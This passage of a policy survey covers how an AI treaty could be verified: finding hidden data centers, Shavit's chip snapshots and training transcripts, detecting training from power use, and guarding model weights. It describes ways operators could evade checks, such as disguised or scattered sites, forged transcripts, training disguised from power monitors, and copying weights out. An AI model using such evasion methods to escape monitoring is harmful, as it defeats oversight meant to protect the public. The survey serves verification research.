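| 10,000 | 14 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |

An operator could hide a larger data center by disguising it as another industrial site. An aluminum smelter that uses 40 megawatts would not look suspicious, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to visit every smelter to check that none has become a data center. An operator could also put AI chips in an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide can draw more than 10 megawatts, and that most of the industry's power goes to work other than AI.

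*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a data center could be hidden on the seabed. Satellites will probably miss the heat from a running underwater data center unless the water is shallow and calm. Construction is easier to spot, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Repairs are a bigger obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, by unplugging or cleaning a connection. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to build underground or inside a disguised factory.

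The Meta figures also apply to hidden sites on land, where 29,000 chips would suffer about 14 interruptions a day at the same failure rate. The operator would therefore need technicians on site, and any of them might reveal the site to others.

Governments can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Someone working on a secret state project faces much greater danger and may have no safe way to contact a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. But inspectors can't interview the staff of a site they don't know about. Scher and colleagues would instead keep track of the people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide,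 and ask where they now work. That might well uncover a secret project, but it would seriously intrude on the lives of people who aren't suspected of anything.

### Spreading the run over many small sites

The operator could use 29 sites with 1,000 chips each instead of one 40-megawatt building. Companies already train models across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini. The links between distant sites are slower, but the sites don't have to exchange results after every step. If the model has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, a full copy is 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Sites that synchronize every few hours would therefore lose little time, though the model may learn somewhat less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state determined to cheat could easily accept a 30% penalty. In this example, that would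 mean about 38 sites instead of 29.

Spreading the run out would therefore probably defeat satellites and power monitoring, but the operator would still have to obtain 29,000 to 38,000 chips. He would also have to equip and staff dozens of buildings, each with its own chance of a leak. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and treat the search for data centers as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that, as violations come to require less compute, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They add that if verifiers track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden stocks once, when the treaty begins.

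Undeclared training runs become easier to hide over time because they need less power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a run that takes 40 megawatts today would, with chips three years newer, take about 10 megawatts, which is around the limit of reliable satellite detection. Better training methods have also cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's number each year. If both trends lasted three years, a capability that once took 40 megawatts would take less than 0.4. This is one reason MIRI's treaty would ban research into better training methods, including methods for training across scattered sites.

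A stricter limit also makes hiding easier, because a smaller site can break it. MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the running example, so about 290 chips drawing 0.4 megawatts could break it in 100 days. By Scher and colleagues' own ratings, satellites and power monitoring would do little to help find a site that small, so the verifier would depend mostly on sales records and informants.

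### Data centers as targets

Visible data centers are also central to a strategy that requires no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can deter each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement the three call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others would disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Since every state would expect this, none should try. Deterrence works best when data centers are large, easy to find and hard to defend. Scher and colleagues count this vulnerability as an advantage of gathering chips into a few facilities, though a government that fears attack may see it as a reason not to gather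 them.

Critics object that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough to know when to act. A satellite image shows the size of a data center but not how capable its models are, and a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm that needs no new building. Deterrence also depends on being able to find a rival's compute, as Teague and colleagues point out, so a state that can hide or scatter its chips has less to fear from sabotage. Mistakes would also be more dangerous, because a state that relied on sabotage might attack a smelter it mistook for a data center, while an inspectorate would only waste a visit.

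## Checking training runs and keeping custody of model weights

A verifier who has found a data center still doesn't know what its chips compute. Workload attestation is meant to establish this by having the operator declare the work and supply evidence that the verifier can test. The best-known design, from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), covers only large training runs on specialized AI chips.

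### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds part of the weights and updates that part after every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in control software interrupts training at random moments and copies those weights to the operator's storage. If the copies were made at fixed times, the operator could put harmless weights in place just before each one. The software also computes a hash of the weights, a short code that serves as a fingerprint because nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The chip keeps the hash where the operator cannot alter it.

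A snapshot reveals little on its own, so the operator must also keep a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). At first, the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript, which prevent the operator from changing it later but do not reveal its contents.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from a registry and visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They do the usual checks of serial numbers and tampering, and also read the stored hashes. The operator must produce a matching transcript for every hash. Rerunning the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier reruns a few short stretches. It starts from one checkpoint, processes the data that the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint.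 The result only has to match closely, because small hardware variations prevent exact repetition.

All this happens in a sealed cluster that both sides trust and that releases only a verdict. The cluster can also check the total number of operations, the kind of data, or the finished model's test scores.

### How many chips to inspect

A randomly chosen chip exposes a forbidden run if it took part in the run and recently saved a snapshot. Shavit multiplies the probabilities of these two conditions, calculates how many chips to sample for a high enough chance that at least one exposes the run, and spreads the sampling over the length of the run.

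The 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 11,600 chips from a stock of 100,000 H100s, or 11.6%, if chips work at full speed, as Shavit cautiously assumes. If a chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Each chip picked for inspection therefore has an 11% chance of exposing the run, and 20 picks give a 90% chance of at least one hit. Spreading those picks over 100 days means inspecting about six chips every 30 days, or 72 a year. With a stock of ten million chips, the verifier would need to inspect about 7,600 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so eight inspectors could do this.

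The 90% figure holds only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, because the operator could have stopped there. To catch runs that only just reach the 10^26 threshold, the verifier can do the calculation with half the threshold, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Shavit presents the design as a set of problems still to be solved and acknowledges its limits. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so the design relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The chips' software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and until it can, some chips would have to be exempt. The design does not cover smaller training runs, including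 further training of an existing model.

### Forged transcripts

The hardest of these problems is confirming that a transcript is genuine. Shavit took the idea of rerunning stretches of training between checkpoints from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which Jia and colleagues introduced it as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. For that purpose, a forgery matters only if it takes less computation than honest training. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described attacks that produced false proofs, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found further weaknesses.

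A treaty needs stronger proofs than these. A government hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a forgery, and it has the real transcript to work from. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether the declared data produced the weights. One of their checks relies on a model briefly performing unusually well on data it has just processed. Their methods caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning, but may miss new ones. Shavit sees one advantage for the verifier, which can keep some tests secret because the operator must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face.

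### Recomputing declared work

Shavit's design depends on software inside the chip, which a rival government might not trust. A network tap collects evidence from the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all data entering or leaving a data center, while the operator stores the data itself. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the same output.

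As with chips, checking a modest sample is enough. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data passes through the gateway. Simple optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the data center unnoticed. It does not directly detect the run itself, and a model that the operator uses only on site may never need to leave. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the cables between chips. Inspectors must also make sure that no cable or radio bypasses the gateway, and the facility has to allow for AI outputs that don't repeat exactly.

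Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors but only three include rerunning declared work, or recomputation. The technology for recomputation is still at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design that they think a small team could turn into a demonstration device in a few months. Two pilots were under way in 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the outcome, including failures. The essay gives no results from either pilot.

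### Detecting training from power use

Training leaves a recognizable pattern in a chip's power use, and four studies in 2026 tested whether a verifier could detect it. They differ mainly in where they measured power use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and sampled the current ten million times a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data center and looked for the cycle, repeated roughly once a second, in which chips compute and then exchange results.

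The fourth study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), reversed the approach by recording the permitted work and flagging anything that looked different, instead of teaching software to recognize training.

| Study | Data | Overall result | Against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (June) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Classified 98.2% correctly | 43–87% |
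| Gargiulo and Kulp (September) | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | Classified 97% of undisguised work correctly | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues (October) | Simulated data-center power | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows | As low as 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Kimpson (November) | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | At least 99.9% |

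The last row looks best partly because Kimpson did not test the disguise that caused the most trouble in the first two studies. His monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it has failed.

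Disguising a training run takes extra time or compute. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. In the simulated data center, the disguise that escaped detection most often required 93% more compute to train an equally good model, and another required 267% more. If the lower figure applied to the 10^26-FLOP run, the operator would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000, or almost twice as much time. But Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with only 30 million weights, and a frontier developer might find a disguise that requires less extra compute.

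False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's software misclassified about 3% of other work as training. If 100,000 chips were serving customers, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms at any one time. A verifier would have to look for thousands of chips triggering alarms together, as a large training run should cause. The built-in readings also pass through the operator's software, so the verifier needs protected hardware to rely on them. A separate probe avoids this but can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even users' text.

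Power use reveals much less about how many operations the chips performed, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy needed for one operation varies widely, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip, they calculated that in the worst case, power readings cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work and knew more about how the chips were operating, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

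If these percentages held for H100s, an operator with about 28,000 declared chips could fit the secret run into the 41% margin. With the 5.9% limit, the operator would need almost 200,000 declared chips. Power meters are therefore much more useful alongside recomputation than on their own.

### Reinforcement learning

These methods mostly assume that training and inference are separate, which is less true of reinforcement learning. There, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same kind of computation as running a model for customers, and it can take much of the compute.

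A power monitor might therefore identify the chips that adjust the weights but mistake the rest for chips serving customers. None of the four studies appears to have tested reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart suggest a barrier that works like fixed sets of chips. Links between groups of, for example, 128 chips would be fast enough to carry text but too slow for training updates. This would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than ordinary training, because the chips producing attempts mainly send out text, although they still need regular copies of the new weights.

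A treaty could avoid part of the problem by counting every operation that contributes to a model, including the attempts. The operator would declare them as part of the run, and the verifier could recompute a sample. But Shavit's defense against forgery is weaker for reinforcement learning. He suggests that operators commit to their training data before a run starts, when they cannot yet know what a false transcript would have to match. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious solution.

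### Keeping the weights in known places

Once a model is trained, checking compliance with rules on its use requires control of the weights. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier can monitor inference only if it knows every running copy of the model and can confirm that each one has the agreed safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests. Watching every chip that could run a copy would mean controlling nearly all AI chips. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them would depend on chips that may not be secure enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider weight custody the most promising approach, because if the weights never leave a few monitored sites, the verifier has to watch only those sites.

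Custody also helps enforce a ban on untested models. The verifier can compare a hash of the weights that passed the tests with a hash of the weights used to serve users. If the hashes match, the models are identical. But even a trivial update changes the hash, so developers who often adjust their models would need to keep a secure record of every change or repeat the tests.

The most detailed plan for such sites is a computer security draft published in March, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). It describes how an AI company could protect its models from the most capable governments. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want companies to be able to reach this standard, Security Level 5 (SL5), by 2028 or 2029. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and without a direct network connection to any other enclave. Only approved software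 could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave per second.

This last measure works because a model is so much larger than its answers. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it out at one megabit per second would take 93 days. A popular public service needs a much higher limit. If a million people each received a kilobit of text per second, the enclave would have to allow a gigabit per second, and at that speed someone could copy out the whole model in a little over two hours. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind internal use by a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Their enclaves would also make it difficult to train one model across several sites, because large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

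The chips are a weak point because they must decrypt the weights to use them. The draft calls for chips that resist tampering and perhaps erase their data when they detect it, but commercial security features are not designed to withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a July agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. It ranks designing and building a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth among its ten most important priorities.

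The SL5 draft protects a company against thieves and disloyal staff. Such a plan would need a major change before a treaty could rely on it, because the company or its government might be the one copying the weights. Scher and Thiergart say that the security would have to withstand the developer itself and that other countries would have to be able to verify it. Foreign inspectors would then need to examine some of the best-guarded rooms in the industry.

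### Stolen, copied and published weights

Custody has to begin during training, because an operator could copy the weights before the verifier starts watching them. Shavit's transcripts make this harder because they require the operator to store many checkpoints. The later ones are almost as valuable as the finished model, so the site has to guard all of them. Even a perfect record at the official sites will not reveal a secret copy.

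A stolen model may not need a data center. Shavit notes that some models run on consumer graphics cards, which his design deliberately doesn't cover. Intelligence agencies might notice a powerful model from its effects on an economy or an army, but Scher and Thiergart warn that its use for AI research or cyberattacks could be much harder to detect.

Some developers deliberately give up custody of their model weights by publishing them. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for anyone to download. Publication lets outside researchers study a model and lets users run it without depending on its maker, but no verifier can then count the copies or make sure that users keep the safeguards in place. A verifier could still check large data centers that run a published model or train it further, but it could not check smaller users. Because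 governments cannot recall weights after publication, a treaty that relies on custody must require approval before a developer publishes them.
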